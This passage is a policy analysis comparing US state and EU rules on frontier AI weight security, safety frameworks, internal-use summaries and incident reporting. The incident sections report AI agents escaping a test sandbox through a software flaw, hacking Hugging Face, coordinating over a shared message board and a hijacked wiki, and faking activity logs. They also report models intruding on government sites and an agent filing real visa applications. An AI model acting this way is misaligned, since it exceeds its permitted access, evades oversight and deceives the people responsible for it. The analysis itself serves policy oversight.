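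An assessment against a named attacker comes closest to answering the question governments care about. For SL3, RAND recommends testing by an elite, well-funded outside team with access to the system's design and code, so that the test also covers what an insider could do. If such a team spends three months and $500,000 without reaching the weights, that is good evidence that criminals with similar means would fail too, but weak evidence that a state would. A realistic test of SL5 would take a thousand specialists and up to a billion dollars. No developer could commission one, so any claim to have reached SL5 will depend on expert judgement.

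Chips can produce a narrower kind of attestation. In confidential computing, a processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it and issues a cryptographic proof of which software it is running. An outsider can check that proof without trusting the developer. But the proof covers only that machine, and a thief may find another copy of the weights on a less protected one. RAND warned that a single forgotten copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security.

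### What the rules ask for

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report how they protected training and weights, but did not define the "sophisticated threats" to training that it mentioned. One company could have described defences against criminals and another defences against foreign intelligence services, and both would have met the requirement.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (quoted in Kodama and Chen). "Unreleased" most likely refers to the weights rather than the model, so a chatbot with millions of users would still be covered if its weights had never been published. The clause also covers tampering, which matters because someone could do harm by secretly altering a model without stealing it. New York and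 Illinois require a similar description, and Kodama and Chen note that New York requires more detail in the framework as a whole.

None of the three states sets a minimum level of security. California can fine a developer that does not follow its own published practices, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the description vague. A court could test little in a promise of "industry-standard access controls", whereas a developer that promises to review every employee's access each month breaks its framework if it misses a month.

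The EU Code of Practice sets a minimum but does not name a RAND level. Signatories must state a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers who are not states. The Code's glossary describes the outsiders as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure, but no prior access to the target. This wording is almost identical to RAND's description of an SL3 attacker. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors" and take account of what the developer's models can do. A developer whose model would be valuable to a foreign army should therefore probably include states, but the Code leaves that judgement to the developer.

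Signatories must then meet the goal with measures from a list in the Code's appendix, which includes:

- a register of every device and place where weights are stored;
- encryption of stored and transmitted weights, with at least 256-bit security;
- a check at least every six months of which people and programs can access the weights;
- background checks on staff and contractors who could get at them;
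- sandboxes, isolated environments that keep a model from copying itself out;
- outside security reviews and frequent red-teaming, as appropriate to the risk.

The list also includes confidential computing "as appropriate", which RAND reserves for SL4. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the EU's AI Office.

The Code exempts a model from all of these security duties if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing something worse than a free alternative. But the security commitment does not specify which capabilities to compare, so a developer whose model is worse than an open one at mathematics and coding but better at virology would have some room to argue that it is exempt. The UK AI Security Institute estimates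 that open models trail closed ones by only months, so a model that needed full protection at its release might need none under the Code a year later.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Minimum attacker | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | Protections for training and weights | "Sophisticated threats" to training, undefined | Commerce Department |
| California, New York, Illinois | Practices for securing unreleased weights | None | The public |
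| EU Code of Practice | Security goal, every measure, how the measures meet the goal, and any departures from the list | Insiders and an outside group close to RAND's SL3 | AI Office in full; the public in summary, where needed |

All these rules mainly protect the model and the computers it runs on. They do much less to protect the research ideas behind the model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found harder to guard because an employee can pass one on in a short conversation. A rival who stole such ideas would still have to pay for a training run, but it would cost less.

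### What developers say in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, recommends that the whole industry secure certain models "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but does not commit Anthropic to that level. The recommendation covers models that reach CB-2, the company's threshold for new chemical or biological weapons, and models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include "a number of noteworthy security controls", and to fund ambitious research projects on defending against the best-resourced attackers. It had launched those projects by April.

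Anthropic argues that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one company stopped work until it reached SL4 and the others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research centre, describes this position as a change from the older policy, under which Anthropic would have paused if it could not put the required protections in place in time. The argument is somewhat persuasive when several companies hold equally capable models, because a thief who cannot steal one can try another. It is much weaker for a company in the lead, because no rival has a model as good to steal.

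The difference between plan and recommendation became more important in November 2026, when Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic's own recommendation says developers who reach that threshold probably need about SL4. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to meet safety standards, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave better security as one reason, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). It has also called for a federal law with security requirements for weights, as reported in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

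Outsiders learn very little from a phrase like "noteworthy security controls". METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, shows how a company could be more specific. In one version, the developer promises to reach SL3 before it develops a model that solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. METR cautions that the measures in its template may not be sufficient, but a reader can at least tell which attacker the company plans to defend against and when the promise applies.

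Outside assessments add little information about how weights are protected. The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, is among the broadest. Its panel of seven experts worked from public documents and a company survey, and gave none of the nine companies more than a C+ overall. None of the index's 37 indicators specifically covers weight security. The closest covers rewards for people who report system vulnerabilities. The institute found that leading developers' frameworks sometimes lacked measurable thresholds and genuinely independent audits. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had published no framework, although all three release the weights of many of their models and so have fewer to protect. A high grade in the index is therefore not evidence that a company could protect its weights from criminals, let alone from states.

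### Whether disclosure helps the thief

An attacker can also use a full list of security measures to see which ones are missing, and the EU's list of departures from the standard measures would be especially useful to a thief. RAND accepted that companies hold information they cannot responsibly share, and its SL4 benchmark includes treating details of the security system as sensitive.

Cryptographers have long followed the opposite principle, that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The principle works well for encryption and for a data centre's access rules. It works less well for an unpatched server or a site that has not yet installed new hardware, where secrecy gives the company time to fix the problem.

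As with weapons tests, a developer can safely publish some of the details: the class of attacker it aims to stop, the date and budget of its last outside test, and whether that test covered everywhere it keeps weights. The number of people who can read the weights directly would also be informative and is probably safe to publish. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

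The rest should be itemised in a confidential report. "We encrypt our model weights" could be true of a company that encrypts them in storage but leaves them readable in memory on thousands of machines. An itemised entry would state how many registered copies exist, how many the company encrypts in storage, in transit and in use, and when somebody last checked. If 38 of 40 copies meet the company's own rule, a regulator can ask about the other two. The EU Code already works roughly this way. The AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, while any public summary may omit sensitive details. Regulators could further reduce the risk of a leak by inspecting the most sensitive entries at the developer's offices and keeping no copy.

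## Routine reports to the public and to regulators

Frontier developers report most of this information in three routine documents. A safety framework describes how the company assesses and reduces severe risks across all its frontier models. A model report covers one model at its release. An internal-use summary covers the risks of models used inside the company, including models it may never release. California, New York and Illinois require all three. The EU's Code of Practice requires a framework and a model report, but no separate periodic report on internal use.

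### The safety framework

Under the state laws, large developers publish their frameworks on their own websites, and no official has to approve them. The copy of SB 53 kept by AGORA lists ten topics for these frameworks. Three concern the danger from models: the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, the safeguards that apply once tests reveal such abilities, and the risks of using models in-house. The other seven concern the company's procedures: who reviews the tests before a model goes into wide use, when the company updates the framework, and how it uses outside assessors, follows recognised standards, secures unreleased weights, responds to incidents and makes staff follow the framework.

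A developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. For example, a company that seldom uses outside assessors could probably comply by saying so.

New York lists the same ten topics but requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. In *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck suggests that the change of verb may make no practical difference. The words "in detail" probably matter more, and New York's regulator can make rules on how much detail is enough. Illinois uses California's wording but does not require frameworks until January 2028. Gluck adds that neither California nor New York explicitly requires any particular test.

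The EU Code is much more prescriptive. A signatory's framework must set risk tiers, state what safeguards the company will need at each tier, and estimate when the company will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far. The framework must also set points during development, such as an amount of training compute, at which the company runs quick tests without waiting for the full assessment. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code expects evaluators doing the full assessment to be able, where appropriate, to see the model's internal activity and written reasoning and to test a version with few safeguards.

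| Subject | What the state laws require | What the EU Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | A description of the company's own thresholds | Measurable tiers, including at least one not yet reached |
| Outside evaluators | A description of how the company uses them | Independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" |
| Evaluators' working conditions | Nothing specific | Adequate access, documents, staff and computing power, with at least 20 business days recommended |
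| Forecasts | Nothing specific | An estimate of when the company will pass its highest tier so far |

The Code still leaves a lot for companies to decide, since it repeatedly uses words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" and lets each signatory set its own tiers. But an official can ask a signatory why its evaluators had five days instead of 20, whereas a California official could ask only whether the company had done what its framework promised.

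There is a reasonable case for the American approach. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that companies hold much of the expertise and that AI changes so quickly that premature rules could entrench bad methods. Having companies describe their methods first gives legislators evidence for stricter rules later, but only if the descriptions are specific enough to compare.

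The two systems also differ in who can read the framework. In the US, the public gets it with some redactions. In the EU, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gets the full text within five business days of the company adopting it, while the public gets a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The Code also influences companies that have not signed it, such as Meta. Kodama and Chen quote the Commission's suggestion that these companies compare their own measures with the Code's, and its warning that they may receive more requests for information.

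### The report on each model

Every frontier developer must publish what the state laws call a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer's report contains very little about safety. It gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results of those assessments, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They may put all this in a system card, the long technical document that leading companies already publish with a new model.

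The report is due by the time the model is released, so officials may first read it on the day customers start using the model. Giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A company that offered an unfinished model to a hundred business customers and asked for comments would have to argue that evaluation was the main purpose to rely on this exception.

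The developer also decides, in its framework, what counts as a substantial modification. If it improves a model slightly every month, each update may be too small to require a new report, even if together they make the model far more capable by the end of the year. Under a careful framework, the developer would compare each version with the last one it reported on, not with the previous month's.

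The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to provide their summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can check claims about models more easily. The Act does not prescribe a common format, so the files may be hard to compare. The start date for release reports is slightly unclear. The Act postpones only the framework and the yearly audit to 2028, which suggests that release reports are due from January 2027. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists those reports among the duties that begin in 2028.

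The EU's model report is longer and mostly confidential. A signatory sends it to the AI Office by the time of release, although a signatory acting in good faith may send an interim version and complete it within 15 business days. The report describes the model and its training, and includes any reports by outside evaluators. It must explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that judgement would no longer hold. The company must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

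A model report must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This goes some way towards the raw data that Chaudhry wanted American officials to collect in 2024, but five samples are too few to reveal a rare failure. If a model gives dangerous help in one run out of a hundred, the chance that five random samples include such a run is

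1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 5%.

The AI Office can ask for more samples, and for weapons tests it probably should.

European regulators therefore learn more about each model than American regulators do, but the American public has a stronger right to a report than the European public. A large developer that sells in both markets already has to gather the evidence for the EU, so its American summaries should take little extra work.

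### The summary of internal use

Some of the most serious risks may arise before a model reaches the public. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that developers often run their most advanced models in-house, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a group of agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, with the usual cyber safeguards off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Because OpenAI had not released the research model, it did not have to publish a transparency report on it.

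Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months. It covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of the developer's models. In New York the summary goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and in Illinois it goes to the Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. A developer in California may choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the state in writing. New York's regulator must agree to a different schedule, and the Illinois agency apparently must too.

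None of the three laws defines "internal use" or specifies what a summary must contain. A company could argue that a test like OpenAI's was evaluation rather than use. A company that made no assessment in a given quarter would also have nothing to summarise. It could not put off assessments for long, because its framework must explain how it assesses internal use and it must follow that framework, but it decides how often to make them.

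An earlier version of SB 53 would have made the assessments public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed them from the public documents and replaced them with the confidential summaries. Gluck nevertheless reads the transparency report as including internal-use assessments. The text partly supports that reading, because large developers must summarise the assessments of a model they carried out under their framework, and the framework covers internal use. But given the committee's account, legislators probably did not intend this.

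Three months is a long gap between reports because frontier models can improve a lot in that time. The big jump in Palisade's self-replication results, for example, came between two Claude models released about three months apart. If a company starts using a much stronger model the day after it sends a summary, the state may not hear of it for three months.

The lack of required detail is a bigger weakness. A company could write that it had assessed the internal use of its models under its framework and found the risk low. That sentence would arguably satisfy the statutes, but an official could not check anything in it. In April 2026, Delaney and co-authors proposed a detailed internal risk report. To be more useful than a short summary, a report of that kind would have to let the reader follow the company's reasoning. For OpenAI's research model, that would mean stating:

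- how its hacking skills compared with those of the released models;
- which safeguards staff had switched off, and for how long;
- what kept the agents off the internet, and who had tested that barrier;
- how much of the agents' activity a person or a monitor checked;
- why the company thought the remaining risk was acceptable.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is closer to this than anything the state laws require. But a detailed report takes much longer to write and would be far more damaging if it leaked. Companies could limit the work by writing a full report when a substantially stronger model enters internal use, then sending brief updates each quarter. The updates would then have a fixed baseline, which the statutory summaries lack.

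### Registering in New York

New York opened its online portal for registering large developers on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The portal belongs to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will also receive the internal-use summaries, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT is very new and got its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Under the text printed by the New York State Senate, registered developers share the office's running costs.

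A privately held company must list in its disclosure statement everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more, so it may have nobody to name. Both kinds of company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the details change or they transfer ownership of the model. Illinois has a similar requirement from the same date, but with yearly renewal.

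Registration is useful mainly because DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. California has no such list, so outsiders have to work out for themselves which companies its law covers.

### One model, from first use to release

Suppose a large, privately held Californian company trains a model called Heron with more than 10^26 operations. The company sells in New York, Illinois and the EU, has signed the Code, and already has a framework and current registrations. The year is 2028, when all the Illinois duties apply, and the company sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each calendar quarter. The table leaves out the yearly audit in Illinois and the copyright and training-data documents that the EU requires for general-purpose models.

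| Date | Event | Document and reader |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2027 | The company learns that Heron will pass the EU threshold | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks |
| 1 March 2028 | Staff start using Heron | None |
| 31 March | First quarter ends | Internal-use summary to three state agencies, if the company has assessed the risk |
| 10 April | Outside evaluators get access | None |
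| 15 May | The company raises a danger threshold in its framework | Full text to the AI Office by 22 May; new version and reasons to the public by 14 June |
| 1 June | Release | Transparency report to the public, with machine-readable summaries for Illinois; model report to the AI Office; public summary of that report if needed |
| 30 June | Second quarter ends | Internal-use summary to three state agencies |
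| 1 December | Six months after release | Updated model report to the AI Office, unless an exception applies |

Heron needs no new registration, because the disclosure statements identify the company, not its models. The company's staff can use Heron for a month before any state agency receives a document that might mention it. The public may have to wait three months for one, until the release.

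The May change is more worrying because the states give a developer 30 days to publish a changed framework. On a plain reading, this company could release Heron under a looser threshold and tell the public two weeks later. A transparency report that mentioned the new threshold would prevent that delay, but the statutes require only summaries of the assessments and their results.

If the company decided never to release Heron, it would not have to produce the transparency report or the model report in the table. It would only have to submit the notice in Europe and the confidential summaries in the US, and the public might never learn that the model existed.

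### Redactions and public-records laws

Under all three state laws, a developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the redaction's purpose, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

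The company first decides which redactions are necessary. Trade secrecy is the easiest justification to overuse. A trade secret is roughly any information that is valuable because competitors lack it, and a company could claim that about almost every detail of its testing. Redacting a bad test result would be harder to defend, since embarrassment alone doesn't make something a trade secret. A useful notice would describe what was removed and why, for example that the company removed the prompts from two biological tests because they would help an attacker, instead of just "removed for confidentiality".

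The state laws do not automatically give officials the unredacted framework or transparency report. New York's regulator may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. The Illinois auditors will see full versions.

Developers send the internal-use summaries directly to a state agency, and public-records laws normally let anyone request documents that an agency holds. All three legislatures therefore exempted the summaries from those laws. In California, for example, a journalist would have no right under the Public Records Act to get a company's summary from the Office of Emergency Services. New York extends the exemption to any report that DIGIT passes to another government body.

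As with the answers that BIS would have kept secret, the exemption encourages candour but stops outsiders from finding out if a summary is empty. California's yearly public report on incidents does not have to cover the summaries, even in anonymised form. New York and Illinois let their agencies add anything relevant to model safety to their yearly reports, starting in 2028 and 2029. The agencies could then publish, for example, how many developers had submitted assessments and how many of those assessments covered unreleased models.

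Officials in different states may also find it hard to share information. New York expressly allows its regulator to share internal-use summaries with other government bodies. The corresponding clauses in California and Illinois mention incident reports but not these summaries. Narayan proposes that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel to other states. Smaller states could then avoid building their own systems, but a single platform holding every developer's summaries would be an attractive target for spies.

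### The first year in California

Nobody outside the state government can say with confidence which companies have fully complied with SB 53. The law created no public register, and the internal-use summaries are secret, so an outsider cannot tell whether a company has sent any. Anthropic has published its Responsible Scaling Policy and system cards for its 2026 models, and OpenAI has published a system card for GPT-6.2, but publication alone does not show that a document meets the law's requirements.

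The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, in which no company scored above a C+, gives some idea of quality. But the grades reflect the panel's view of good practice. California's SB 53 sets no minimum quality, so a company could earn a poor grade and still comply. The three Chinese developers that had published no framework break the law only if they meet both its compute and revenue tests, and none of the models that Epoch placed above the compute threshold in May 2026 is Chinese.

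The Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues appeared in November 2026, a little over a year after SB 53 passed and ten months after it took effect. In that time, they write, hypothetical risks became documented ones, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Much of their report concerns choices California still has to make, including how detailed frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. They conclude that the state needs better capacity to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents, and that it should prepare for AI that automates AI research. Such automation would happen largely inside companies, so the internal-use summaries are the obvious place to report progress towards it. At present, developers have to mention it there only if they assess it as a catastrophic risk.

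The report's contributors know the subject from the perspectives of both government and AI developers, which is a strength but also a reason for some caution. One writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Singer and colleagues describe California's approach as trusting companies to manage risk while giving government the power to verify their claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. This criticism is especially strong for internal-use summaries, because the press cannot read them. The only obvious ways to discover that a summary is misleading are whistleblowers and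 the agency's follow-up questions.

### Is the paperwork duplicated?

Companies that operate nationally complain that they must satisfy a separate law in each state. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say the Illinois Act adds to "an emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley, parts of New York's law differ markedly from California's.

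Other lawyers stress how similar the laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and thinks they already amount to a national standard in practice. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* suggests that New York's move towards California's text may make it easier to comply in several states.

The comparison of routine documents mostly supports the lawyers who see the three states' laws as consistent. The ten framework topics and the contents of the transparency report are the same in all three states. A framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California and Illinois, and a developer can publish one transparency report for all three if it adds the machine-readable summaries. Internal use requires four summaries a year, and the company can send each one to all three agencies, so it writes four texts and makes 12 submissions.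 The registration forms in New York and Illinois duplicate each other, but they mainly cover names and addresses.

The objection is stronger as a concern about the future. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements without a new law, and agencies in New York and Illinois could require different dates for the internal-use summaries. More states could copy the template and each change a few definitions. A developer would then have to track every difference, even if its safety work stayed the same. "Patchwork" also describes state AI laws as a whole better than it describes these three.

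## Incident reports

Frameworks, model reports and quarterly summaries are due on a schedule or when a model is released. To learn about what goes wrong in between, governments rely on a separate duty to report incidents. The EU and California already impose this duty, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

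- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised changes to them or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

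The fourth kind excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

Stolen weights and loss of control therefore count only if somebody dies or is injured. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights in January and a terrorist group uses them in an attack that injures people in November. The developer would not have to tell California about the theft until it learned of the connection to the attack. That would be in November at the earliest, when the state would already know about the attack.

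Legislators narrowed SB 53 by limiting some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributed this and several other changes to opponents' concerns. Illinois kept the narrow wording in its own law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, ten days before the year's best-known AI intrusion became public.

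The harm requirement also weakens the emergency rule. If a critical safety incident threatens to kill or seriously hurt someone soon, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. On a plain reading, this rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. A theft of weights that threatens lives would not meet that definition until someone had been hurt, so the 24-hour rule would not apply before then.

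Deception is the only category that needs no harm at all, which makes it the only one likely to give the states early warning.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models in the top class to report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission has drafted guidance on these terms, but Freshfields points out that it covers the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, not the one in Article 55. Frontier developers again have to look to the Code of Practice for detail. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model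 weights, even if nobody is hurt.

### Deadlines, recipients and contents

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets deadlines that depend on the kind of harm, while each state has one ordinary deadline and the emergency rule.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
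| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk to life | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
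| EU Code | Death | 10 days | Same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |

A cybersecurity breach has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, probably because an attack may still be spreading, so officials can do more with an early report.

When a reporting period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and a company could argue that it discovered nothing until its investigation ended. The Illinois General Assembly ruled out that argument by starting the 72 hours when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422* (2026) starts the period when there is reasonable belief that an incident has occurred "or" when somebody determines that one has. A developer might argue that it can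 choose the later starting point.

A state report can be very short, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The forms in all three states also cover whether the incident involved internal use of a model. California's portal also accepts reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, but officials have to review only those from developers.

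The EU asks for much more. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a report includes a timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's part in them, corrective action and a root cause analysis. The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

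The public does not see individual reports in any of the three states, because legislators exempted them from public-records laws. Each state will publish anonymised totals every year. California's first totals are due on 1 January 2027 and may be zero, because the definition is so narrow.

### The intrusions of 2026

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test. The agents could reach the outside world only through a service that fetched software libraries, and they found a previously unknown flaw in it. They moved between OpenAI's machines until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and got in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own and disclosed it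 on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI then let outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board, that about 700 joined the attack and that agents faked parts of their activity logs. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

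In a second OpenAI case, from the spring, agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. By then the company's leaders had known about it for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

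That month, Anthropic also reported its fourth intrusion into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, and OpenAI's had reached US and Australian government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model assigned to fill in a practice copy of a US government form had, without hacking, found the real form on a State Department website when the copy failed to load. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August, and the department processed none of them (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

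| Incident | How it became public | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Hugging Face disclosed the attack, then OpenAI identified its models | California said no; OpenAI notified EU authorities |
| Takeover of a German wiki (OpenAI) | Outside researchers found it | Not in California; unclear in the EU, where OpenAI filed a report |
| Intrusions during cybersecurity tests (Anthropic) | Anthropic disclosed them | Not in California |
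| US and Australian government websites (OpenAI) | OpenAI disclosed it | No general US duty |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Anthropic told the government, then the public | No general US duty |

None of these cases became public through a compulsory incident report. US law has no broad requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, according to *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer of 16 September (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Companies may still have to report under more general laws. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data.

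Neither kind of law fits these cases well. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public in October, so the rule for traded companies did not cover it. The notification laws might have required Hugging Face to notify its customers if the agents had taken customer data, but the government would have learned little from those notices about why the agents escaped.

Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately, and that it put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process. The demand does not appear to rest on any statute, and the accompanying guidance from three federal agencies is voluntary.

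### One break-in under each law

In a hypothetical, simpler version of the Hugging Face case, an agent leaves its test environment during an internal hacking test, breaks into another company's server and copies some files. Nobody gets hurt, and the damage comes to a few million dollars.

In California, three of the four incident categories don't apply to OpenAI's case because there was no injury and no catastrophe. The fourth category, deception, has three conditions. Soon after the case became public, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered each condition in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and thought it uncertain whether each was met.

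For this requirement to apply, the agents must have deceived their developer. In July, outsiders did not know whether OpenAI's agents had tried to hide anything or had simply used every available means to solve the task.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. KQED concluded that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the law's wording supports them, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. KQED's reading would let a developer avoid reporting almost any incident that happened during a test.

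Finally, the incident must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in that does little harm falls far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold". But METR's finding about the faked logs, which are much better evidence of deception than an escape alone, came out later that month. It is still doubtful that the last condition was met, although hundreds of agents attacked a company without instructions, which is at least some evidence that a larger attack has become more likely.

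From January, the answer would be the same in New York and Illinois, because the definition is the same. Their deadline is shorter, but it applies only to events that meet the definition.

In the EU, the developer would probably have to report the breach within five days if it was serious, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Next Web points out a possible gap, however, because the duties in Article 55 begin once a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the attack. That would be a weak excuse for OpenAI if GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was already on sale, but a better one for a company whose agents all ran on an unreleased model. OpenAI notified the EU authorities anyway, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which adds that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

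The German wiki incident is harder to classify because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines clearly applies. The Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report but would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported "without undue delay".

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI now wants the state to strengthen SB 53. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the hack, so a company can face questions about an incident it had no duty to report. But he could investigate only because the incident was already public.

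### The AI Incident Reporting Act

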